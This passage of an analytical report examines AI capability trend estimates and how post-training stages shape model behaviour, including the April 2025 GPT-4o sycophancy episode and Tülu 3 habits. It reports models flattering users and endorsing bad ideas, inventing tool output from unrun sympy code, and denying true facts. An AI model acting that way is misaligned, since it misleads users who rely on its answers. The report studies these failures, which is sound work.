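| Date of the bend | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

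The evidence for faster growth is reasonably good, but the size and date of the acceleration are uncertain. Epoch AI did not compare the bend with a smooth exponential curve, and its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint suggests.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) made that comparison by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures. It fitted each curve using only the data up to a certain date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. Across these three, the best predictions came from fitting two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which write out long reasoning before they answer) and one for all other models. But several smoothly accelerating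 curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

The essay *General capability* raises a more basic objection, that modelling assumptions determine how far apart the index places two models. A rise from 120 to 130 is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. If the scale were stretched at the top, steady improvement would look like acceleration. Agreement with other measures is therefore important, though measures built from similar mathematics and coding tests can share the distortion.

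### How the starting point changes the size of the break

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on where the series begins. The latest edition of the index, which Epoch AI published with data from 1 September 2026, starts in 2023. Its record-setting models include these three:

| Model | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 |
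| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 |

The best score rose by 1.42 points in the first 392 days, or 1.3 points a year. It then rose by 34.1 points in the next 744 days, or 16.7 points a year, nearly 13 times as fast. The scores in a mid-2026 edition of Epoch AI's index give rates of about 1.7 and 16.5 points a year, a ratio of about 10. Epoch refits the index as it adds benchmarks and models, and because the earlier rate is close to zero, small changes to old scores change the ratio a lot.

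The early rate is also very imprecise. The 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4's score and from 123.0 to 128.8 for GPT-4 Turbo's. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the early rate could be anywhere from about −4 to +6 points a year.

Neither problem explains why the acceleration is so much larger than the 85 to 90% in Epoch's longer series. The reason is the starting point. In the longer series, the best score rose by 16.6 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The table compares this with the rate up to GPT-4 Turbo from three different starting points, using the same edition of the scores throughout:

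| First model | Release date | Score | Points a year to April 2024 | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 4.2 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 1.4 | 12 |

GPT-4 scored far higher than earlier models and kept the top score for 352 days, longer than any model since. A series that starts with GPT-4 leaves out that jump but includes the long period before another model beat it. If the series starts one day earlier, when the best score was still GPT-3.5's 118.6, the early rate is 8.0 points a year, almost the same as Epoch's fitted slope. The acceleration then falls from about twelvefold to twofold.

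Few benchmarks cover the earliest models in the longer series, so their scores are less certain. Gopher's score, for example, has a 90% interval of 82 to 110. If the true score were 82, the rate from Gopher to GPT-4 Turbo would be 19 points a year, and there would be no acceleration. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, though it reports that leaving those models out would not substantially change its conclusions.

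The rate after April 2024 depends less on the choice of dates. In the latest edition, it falls from 16.7 points a year to 14.6 if the period is extended from GPT-5.5 Pro to the end of August 2026, after one more record. The main disagreement is about how fast models improved before April 2024, and a twelvefold or thirteenfold acceleration mostly reflects GPT-4's long lead.

### METR's doubling times

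METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, appears to show an even larger change of pace. It grows roughly exponentially, so METR fits a straight line to its logarithm and reports how long the horizon takes to double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for an enlarged set of tasks, alongside those for the old set:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
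|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The three windows in the table are nested, so every model released since 2024 contributes to all three figures. The figures are therefore not enough to show that the trend sped up in 2023 and again in 2024. A single break in 2024 would also shorten the doubling time since 2023, even if the trend did not change in 2023. A gradual acceleration, or an unusually slow year in 2023, could produce the same ordering.

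Shorter windows also give noisier slopes. If 20 evenly spaced releases scatter around a constant trend, the slope fitted to the last eight has about four times the standard error of the slope fitted to all 20. An analyst who tries several starting dates will often find a recent stretch that looks fast.

Comparing confidence intervals doesn't solve the problem. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the window since 2023, but none for the window since 2024. Its intervals account for the choice of tasks and chance differences between runs, but not for the scatter of models around the trend, which is the noise a break test has to compare any change against. Ordinary interval comparisons also assume independent estimates, and estimates from overlapping windows aren't independent.

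A test for a break has to compare the slope before a date with the slope after it. Epoch AI fitted its bent line to METR's older measurements and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Dividing the doubling time since 2019 by the one since 2024, on the old tasks, would suggest 80%. Both figures are uncertain, but the difference between them shows how much nested windows can exaggerate a change.

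#### How the new tasks changed the trend

METR's change of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the models had not changed. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The newer tasks may be better, but they measure a slightly different ability, and METR attributes the new trend partly to a different distribution of difficulty. The sets of models also differed somewhat, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33.

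The longest series has a further flaw because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and instead joined their old estimates to new ones for later models. The measurement method therefore changes at about 2023, close to where an analyst might look for a break. If the new tasks would also have lowered the oldest models' horizons, the combined series understates early growth and exaggerates the acceleration.

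METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. The January figures predate this correction, but it changes the trend only modestly. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon had doubled about 6.5 times. Cutting the last value by 20% removes a third of one doubling, so growth would be about 5% slower.

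Measurements of newer models can't show whether growth in time horizons has continued to accelerate. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and it added Claude Mythos Preview with that warning in May 2026.

### Training on the test task

A trend can also change because developers start training models for the kind of test it is based on. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) provides the clearest example. The paper distinguishes this practice from contamination, in which the test questions leak into the training data. Training on the test task means using similar material, such as multiple-choice questions or worked mathematics problems, which many developers consider legitimate.

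They compared 53 base models (models without separate fine-tuning for chat), from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that need several steps. For each test, they fitted the equation

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + ε

A is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. C is the pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Below the threshold c, more compute doesn't help, and above it accuracy rises linearly with log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute.

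The estimated advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K, both statistically significant. A reader could take this as evidence that developers had found much more efficient ways to train models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 examples (30 million tokens) for MMLU and 600,000 examples (200 million tokens) for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining gap was half a point or less on both tests and not significant.

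They checked the explanation by creating a similar gap on purpose. They fine-tuned a random half of the older models on the task data, and that half then led the other by 9 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both halves on the task data removed most of this gap too, leaving less than 1 point on MMLU and less than 2 on GSM8K.

Results on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, suggest that familiarity with the question format matters. Newer models had almost no advantage when the evaluation compared the probabilities they assigned to the text of each possible answer, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorising the questions would not readily explain why the lead depends on the format.

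#### Could the adjustment remove real progress?

The adjustment equalises knowledge as well as familiarity with a format, since six hundred thousand worked problems can teach an older model mathematics. If newer models had learned the same mathematics during pretraining, they really were better at it when released, and people who used them without further training would have benefited. Equal scores after fine-tuning show that the older models could catch up with relatively little training, but not that they had the same ability before it.

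This objection is weaker for MMLU. The test covers a wide range of subjects, and each model was pretrained on at least 300 billion tokens, which is at least 10,000 times the 30 million used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on so little text probably taught the older models how to answer such questions more than it taught them facts.

Accuracy still rose strongly with pretraining compute after the adjustment, so the method preserves at least one real advantage and doesn't simply make all models equal. But the randomised experiment shows only that the method removes an advantage created by task training. To show that it preserves other kinds of progress, researchers would need to apply it to models with a known improvement from another source, such as a better architecture, and find that the improvement remains.

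The results are therefore good evidence that the large gap in released scores did not reflect a general gain in training efficiency, but weaker evidence that there was no such gain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that newer models still modestly improved the best accuracy available for a given amount of computing.

The results also do not show that anything changed suddenly in November 2023. A gradual increase in task training would also produce a gap between older and newer models. When the researchers instead divided the models by whether their training data was mainly English, they found similar gaps. They treat this as a robustness check, but it also means the date may not be special.

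The study doesn't directly explain Epoch's acceleration either, since it appeared in July 2024 and covers only base models with open weights. It does show that changing the training data can produce a large apparent gain on benchmarks. The same practice could raise an index built from many benchmarks if developers prepared for most of them.

### What else changed in 2024

Reasoning models are the leading explanation for faster progress. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

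A jump in scores in September could produce an estimated bend in the spring, because the bent line cannot jump and has to start rising early to reach the later scores. This could explain why Epoch's estimated bend comes five months before these releases, with a 90% interval that ends in August. On the day o1-mini appeared, Epoch's line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for the others. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024.

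Reasoning models may not account for all of the change. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score among non-reasoning models rose from 127.6 to 137.6, or about 11 points a year. That is faster than Epoch's estimate of 8.3 points a year for the period before April 2024, though ten months is a short time for measuring a trend.

The term "reasoning model" also covers several changes that arrived together. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and the written reasoning itself. Distinguishing these changes matters for forecasts. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly.

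Developers also directed much of this training at mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch's April 2026 report concentrate on these subjects. The fourth is based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Its scores followed a single straight line, which fits the idea that progress sped up mainly on the kinds of task developers trained for. However, the WeirdML series has only about a year of data before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

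More frequent releases may also have contributed to the acceleration. Since GPT-4 lost the lead in February 2024, the typical record has lasted about seven weeks. When more models are released in each period, the highest score tends to be higher even if the average model improves no faster. Epoch tried to limit this effect by interpolating between records and by analysing only the main numbered releases from three developers. Its broad conclusions held in both cases, so frequent releases are unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

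## Finding the cause from released models and stage checkpoints

Like reasoning models, most updates combine several changes, which may include new training data, a different objective and a different architecture. Outsiders normally see only the models before and after the update, so they can attribute a change in behaviour to the update as a whole, but not to any one part of it.

### Two changes and four possible models

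Take an invented developer who changes the training data and the objective in a single update. The behaviour of interest is sycophancy, scored as the share of prompts on which the model agrees with a user who is wrong. Suppose someone could train all four combinations:

| | Old objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 10% | 13% |
| New data | 12% | 30% |

The update raised sycophancy by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. If we change the data first, sycophancy goes from 10% to 12%, so the data accounts for 2 points and the objective for the other 18. If we change the objective first, it accounts for 3 points and the data for 17. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the two changes interact. The data adds 2 points on its own and the objective adds 3, while the remaining 15 points appear only when both changes are present.

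This interaction remains when the analyst converts percentages to odds, a step that makes some interactions disappear. If each change multiplied the odds of a sycophantic answer by its own fixed factor, the two together would give 15.5%, still far below 30%.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, averages over every possible order:

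share of a change = average over all orders of (score once the change is added − score just before)

The data's share is (2 + 17) / 2 = 9.5 points and the objective's is (18 + 3) / 2 = 10.5. The shares always add up to the total, here 20 points. With two changes, each share is the change's separate effect plus half of the interaction. The calculation needs a model for every combination of changes, so three changes need eight models and ten need 1,024.

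Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and the resulting share doesn't predict what would happen if the developer withdrew one of the changes. Going back to the old data while keeping the new objective would lower sycophancy from 30% to 13%, a fall of 17 points, though the data's share is only 9.5. Going back to the old objective while keeping the new data would lower it by 18 points. A developer needs these two figures to decide how to repair the model. To judge whether the new data is safe to use with the old objective, the developer needs the 2-point rise that the data causes under that objective.

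Comparing the two releases gives only the 10% and 30% figures, which are compatible with any results for the new data alone and the new objective alone. If the new data alone gave 30% and the new objective alone gave 10%, the data would be entirely responsible for the difference. Testing the two released models on more prompts would not help, because finding the cause requires results from models with only one of the changes, which nobody outside the company can query and the company may never have trained.

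### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described an interaction of this kind after it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

On 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they might have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence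 that it did so broadly.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no sycophancy rates for the separate changes. It also acknowledged that it had no evaluations tracking sycophancy before deployment, so nobody had measured the equivalents of the 12% and 13% in the invented case. OpenAI's claim that each change looked beneficial rests on other tests, which didn't show whether the change affected sycophancy. The ratings reward might have caused most of the shift by itself, or been harmless without the other changes.

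The rollback couldn't show which change was responsible, because it reversed all of them at once. The emergency system prompt also confounded any tests of ChatGPT on 28 April, because it had already altered the model's behaviour before the old version returned.

### Pairs of related models

Comparing released models from the same family leaves fewer differences that could explain a change in behaviour. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between pairs of gambles. Reasoning models mostly picked the option with the higher expected payoff, and the order and wording of the options had little effect on their choices. Conversational models were less consistent, and both order and wording strongly affected what they chose. To find out why, the researchers compared conversational and reasoning versions of three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B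 and Olmo-3-7B. In each pair, the reasoning version behaved more like a perfect payoff maximiser. The researchers suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor.

Model size is an unlikely explanation because it is the same within each pair. But the two versions differ in more than their mathematical training, and writing out the reasoning might by itself improve a choice between gambles.

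The history of the Olmo pair complicates the explanation further. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the Instruct version of Olmo 3 began its SFT from a checkpoint of the Think version, which had already learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces. If such training were enough to make a model choose rationally, the Instruct version should do so too. Either its later training undid the effect, or it matters whether the model writes out its reasoning when it answers. We can't determine which from the released models. Ge and colleagues' explanation could still be right for the two Qwen pairs.

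### Difference-in-differences

Sometimes an analyst can estimate a missing cell from a group that one of the changes did not affect. Suppose the invented developer's new data is entirely in English, while the new objective applies to every language. Sycophancy on English prompts rises from 10% to 30%, and on German prompts it rises from 8% to 11%. The difference-in-differences estimate is

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group) = 20 − 3 = 17 points

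The change on the German prompts comes from the rest of the update, so subtracting it leaves the effect of the new data. This estimate matches the 17 points in the earlier table, not the 2, because it measures the effect of the data in a model that already has the new objective.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new data, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it concerns a model that doesn't exist, but the analyst can look at earlier updates. If English and German scores moved together through the previous five releases, the assumption is more believable.

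The subtraction can fail in two ways that are especially likely with language models. The first is spillover. English training data may also make the model more sycophantic in German, just as training on insecure code made models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The subtraction would then remove part of the effect it was meant to measure. The second is the choice of scale. Rises from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% multiply the odds by about the same factor, but the first rise is 16 percentage points larger, and an analyst might mistake that difference for an effect.

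#### A test for contamination in OpenGameEval

Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGameEval*, applied the same reasoning to a benchmark in which AI agents build and modify games in Roblox's editor. They tested whether newer models had an unfair advantage from solutions on the public internet. Of the 84 core tasks, 38 are in an April group with public solutions and 46 are in an October group whose solutions the researchers withheld. For each of four model families, they compared the gap in success rate between the two groups in older and newer models. If newer models had learned the public solutions, they should have improved more on the April tasks than on the October tasks.

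The gap changed by an average of −1.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0. It moved in one direction for two families and in the other direction for the other two, so there is no sign that newer models gained disproportionately on either group. But this is weak evidence that contamination was absent, because the interval includes effects nearly as large as a generation of progress. Claude, GPT and GLM models each gained only about 6 points on the core tasks from one generation to the next, and Gemini models gained nothing.

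Turkel and colleagues assume that better models would improve about equally on both groups of tasks, which is their version of the parallel-trends assumption. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because the model families that improved did so on different kinds of work, some on writing scripts and others on changing the game scene. If the April and October groups contain different proportions of these two kinds, scores on the two groups would diverge even without contamination.

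They also note that the test can't detect contamination that both generations share. Two other effects could cancel out in the subtraction. A newer model could have learned something useful about either group from the prompts and automatic checks, which are public for both, and training on the test task would probably help with both groups.

### What a stage checkpoint adds

A developer who publishes a checkpoint after each training stage makes some of the missing comparisons possible. The Allen Institute for AI has done this for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and for Tülu 3, its open post-training of Meta's Llama 3.1. If DPO starts from the SFT checkpoint and the model behaves differently afterwards, something in the DPO stage caused the difference, because both checkpoints share the same architecture and pretraining.

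This still doesn't isolate the objective. A training stage applies a new objective to new data, starting from whatever the previous stages have left in the weights:

change at a stage = f(objective, data, inherited state)

A rise in sycophancy after DPO may come from the objective, which widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers. It may also come from the data, if the preferred answers are more agreeable than the rejected ones. In that case, SFT on the same preferred answers might have had a similar effect. Or the model may already have had a mild tendency to agree, which DPO amplified.

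Stage checkpoints also show only one order of training, and the credit for a stage can depend on its position. In the invented case, the credit for the new data similarly rose from 2 points to 17 when it came second. Measuring how much a stage's position matters requires retraining with the stages in a different order.

### Recall and output breadth in OLMo 2

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether models can recall something they have just read. Each prompt lists several entities, assigns a one-word task to each, adds some distracting text and asks for the task of one entity. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model made far fewer mistakes after SFT:

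| Checkpoint | Failures in 400 trials |
|---|---|
| Base model | 194 |
| After SFT | 58 |
| After DPO | 49 |
| After RLVR | 48 |

Post-training removed 146 failures, 136 of them at SFT. The drop from 58 to 49 could easily be chance if the trials are independent (z is about 0.9).

The order of the stages may explain why SFT appears to teach recall and the later stages do not. SFT started with 194 failures and DPO with only 58, so DPO might have removed many of the same failures if it had come first. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe the comparisons between stages as observational contrasts that do not isolate the effect of an objective. The files published with the paper also lack the raw data behind the four figures, so outsiders can't check those figures.

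A fall in failures also does not show that the model became better at storing the information. A separate classifier that read the base model's internal state identified the right task with 79% accuracy, although the model itself answered correctly only about half the time. After SFT, the classifier's accuracy rose to 95%. SFT may therefore have both made the information easier to read and taught the model to use information it already held.

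Reinforcement learning gave a different result when applied directly to a base model. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a branch of Olmo 3 trained this way with programming rewards. Over 2,400 steps, its accuracy on prompts with ten entities fell from 59% to 51%. This drop is only borderline significant with 300 trials. It does not contradict the flat result for OLMo 2, because the model, the training data, the difficulty of the test and the inherited state all differ.

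During this kind of training, a classifier fitted once, to the base model, lost 15 points of accuracy by the last checkpoint, while one refitted at every checkpoint lost 7. Someone who used only the first classifier would have overstated the change in the model by about a factor of two.

#### Different stages at different sizes

Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a doctoral dissertation, measures how many plausible next tokens a model typically has to choose from. The measure is the branching factor:

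branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Yang measured it for two sizes of OLMo 2 on a story-writing task:

| Model | Drop at SFT | Drop at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT caused the larger drop in the smaller model and DPO caused the larger drop in the bigger one, so a researcher who tested only one size would have blamed whichever stage mattered more at that size. The bigger model kept more of its breadth after SFT and so had more to lose at DPO, which may explain part of the reversal. It doesn't explain why SFT reduced the bigger model's breadth so little. Model size may be the reason, but with only one task and one training run at each size, it could also be a difference in training settings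 or chance.

Yang also examined another public set of checkpoints, in which DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO) start from the same SFT model. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that usually relies on a learned model of human preferences. The branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 at SFT, then to 2.17 with DPO or 2.19 with PPO. Because both methods started from the same weights, any difference between their results could not have been inherited, and the results barely differed. A repeated form of DPO, which collects fresh preferences on the model's latest answers, kept more of the breadth. It changes both the procedure and the data, so we can't say which helped.

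Yang calls this a case study, not a general ranking of methods. But branching from a common checkpoint is a better design than following a single chain of stages, and developers could do it with little extra effort because they already have that checkpoint.

### Lost diversity in Olmo 3

The fullest comparison of stage checkpoints so far covers 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers from each version for every prompt in 15 tasks, from arithmetic to fiction. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured diversity as the average distance between those embeddings, so answers with the same meaning but different wording count as similar.

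Olmo 3 has three branches. Think and Instruct both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), while the six RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks:

| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

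Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came at SFT, whereas Instruct also lost a lot at DPO. Since both branches use the same sequence of methods, the method alone can't determine where diversity disappears. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data, because Think's SFT examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, however, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct finished SFT with 62%, so it was still less diverse than the base model, but the SFT stage itself had raised diversity by 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues note that this recovery may partly be a general effect of retraining a model that has already lost diversity. Training the base model directly on Instruct's examples would show their effect alone.

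The DPO results have a similar problem. Instruct lost 23 points at this stage and Think lost 4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think having little left to lose, which is probably part of the answer. But Instruct lost 37% of the diversity it had when DPO began, and Think lost only 11%, so a proportional loss from different starting levels doesn't explain the whole gap. The preference data also differed. Both branches drew on the same pool of prompts, but Instruct's data left out written reasoning and added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

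In the RL stage, Think gained 4 points and Instruct lost 5. Karouzos and colleagues again attribute the difference to the starting state, since both branches use the same method. The comparison would isolate the effect of the starting state only if the prompts and rewards were also identical.

#### What the models without SFT or DPO show

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make answers more uniform. But these models also improved much less than Instruct and Think, and a stage that hardly changes a model will preserve its diversity whatever the objective. On GSM8K, the set of mathematics problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. When a language model judged their stories against the base model's, their stories won only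 about half the time.

Comparing models at equal accuracy is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics scored about 49%, the same as the Think model with its written reasoning switched off, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. This is some evidence that diversity depends on the training route and not just on the amount of improvement, though the Think model was not trained to answer without its written reasoning.

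Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out a chain of thought forces answers into one pattern. They switched off the reasoning at each stage of the Think branch without changing the weights. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on six tasks with checkable answers, but diversity barely recovered. This rules out answer format as the main cause more convincingly than any comparison between branches could, because only the use of reasoning changed.

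Some of the diversity was also lost because the models made fewer kinds of mistakes, which does not harm users. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was reduced variety among correct answers, but on one programming test less than 10% remained. A single figure for lost diversity combines both effects, and a training stage could cause one without the other.

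### Habits that survive later training in Tülu 3

Average measures such as diversity can hide what happens to a particular learned habit. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that models pick up from accidental patterns in training data. For example, Tülu 3 gives unusually short answers to questions in Malay and Indonesian. They measured the strength of this habit by asking the same questions in English and Malay and calculating the difference between the rates of short answers.

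They repeated the measurement on the 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Comparing these results is a difference-in-differences analysis. If DPO makes all answers longer, the answers to the English questions also get longer. Subtracting that increase leaves the change in the habit, provided that the general change affects both languages equally.

Murray and colleagues report three habits in detail: the short answers, a tendency to write code without any introduction after a certain phrase, and a style of mathematical solution that appears when the question has an elaborate framing. Later training stages sometimes strengthened these habits and sometimes weakened them, but generally did not remove them, and the researchers found no simple rule to predict the changes. Three habits in one model are too few to show how often later training strengthens a habit, but they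 do show that a developer can't assume a habit measured after SFT will persist at the same strength in the released model.

A habit learned in an early stage can also look like a fault in a later one. One of Tülu 3's SFT datasets contains mathematics problems, often written in the typesetting notation LaTeX, and 65% of its solutions use the Python library sympy. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, but it sometimes writes sympy code and invents the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the final model used sympy 50% more often and got fewer answers right. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards correct answers, had not removed the habit.

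An auditor who compared only the last two checkpoints might therefore look for the cause in the reinforcement-learning data, even though the habit came from SFT. Tülu 3's complete training data is public, so an auditor can search it for examples that match a suspicious behaviour, but a match is only a correlation. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause of another habit, in which the model denies true statements about who invented something, by training new models with different numbers of the suspect examples.

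## Retraining experiments and the effect of random seeds

Retraining a model with one part of the recipe changed can show what caused a behaviour, as it did for Tülu 3's tendency to deny true statements about inventors. When a release combines several changes, retraining can also show the effect of each one separately. But two runs of the same recipe produce different models, so the experiment needs enough runs to distinguish the effect of a change from chance.

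### Changing one factor or testing every combination

The simplest design changes one factor at a time. In the invented sycophancy update, this would miss the 15 points that appear only when the data and the objective both change. A factorial design, which trains a model for every combination of factors, reveals such interactions.

A factorial design also estimates effects more precisely from the same number of runs. Suppose a developer has enough compute for eight runs to study three factors, and scores vary between runs of one recipe with a standard deviation of s. Changing one factor at a time requires four recipes with two runs each, so the estimate of each effect compares two runs with two others and has a standard error of s. A factorial design runs all eight combinations once. The estimate of each factor's average effect then compares four runs with four others, which reduces the standard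 error to 0.71s.

Interactions are harder to measure. With two factors and one run per combination, the interaction combines four scores and has a standard error of 2s. If s is 3 points, the standard error is 6 points. The 15-point interaction would then be 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the developer would probably miss a 5-point interaction.

### Opinion mixtures and the order of training

In October 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues reported a large experiment of this kind in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each for training and held back the rest.

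Each pair of groups had eleven training sets, in which the first group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The prompts and the number of examples stayed the same. The experiment used three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) and five sequences of training methods, which gives 495 combinations across all the pairs. One of the methods was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. Only the last stage of each sequence used the mixture under test, and the earlier stages used a balanced mixture.

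They scored each model by how often it gave each group's answer:

agreement = (answers matching group 1) / (answers matching group 1 or group 2)

If p is group 1's share of the training answers, the amplification score is agreement − p when p is above one half and p − agreement when p is below it. For example, after SFT on 60% Democratic answers, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 72%, an amplification of 12 points. The table averages the amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, on questions whose rewritten versions were in the training data:

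| Training sequence | Average amplification, points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 |

The models' answers to the held-back questions also moved towards the more common opinion, but usually by less than the imbalance in the training data.

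Some of the amplification comes from the scoring rule, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that learned to give the Democratic answer with 60% probability on every question would score 100%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score based on the whole distribution of answers, amplification fell for all five sequences, most for SFT, but did not disappear.

It is also doubtful how much the models learned about opinions. Reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the effect of the training mixture, so the models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training methods respond to unbalanced data than about political or religious values.

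#### Reversing DPO and GRPO

Amplification was greater with DPO last in eight of the nine combinations of model and group pair. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that it nearly always samples the same answer. GRPO learns from differences in reward between sampled answers, so it would have little to learn from when it follows DPO.

However, reversing the two methods also changes which one trains on the unbalanced answers, because only the last stage uses them. The two-stage sequences also differ in which method trains on these answers, but they involve no reversal. Their averages are 7.7 points apart, nearly as much as the 8.5 points between the three-stage sequences. Most of the apparent effect of order may therefore come from which method trained on the unbalanced data. Giving DPO and GRPO the same unbalanced mixture in both orders would better separate the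 two effects.

The strength of the evidence also varies between models. Liu and colleagues ran the party experiment with three seeds. In Llama, reversing the order of the methods raised amplification from 0.2 to 17.3 points, while scores at a given mixture varied between seeds by only about 2 points. In OLMo 2, amplification rose from 4.0 to 8.1 points, but scores with DPO last varied between seeds by about 9 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

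### Why balanced DPO can leave a preference in place

Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training removes an existing preference. They started from eleven Llama checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT on nearly balanced data brought all of them to an even split. DPO on balanced data left them near where they started. A checkpoint trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO on data with 60% Democratic answers, and became neutral only when that share was about 70%.

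The DPO objective explains the result with balanced data. If a share p of the training pairs prefers the Democratic answer, the average loss is

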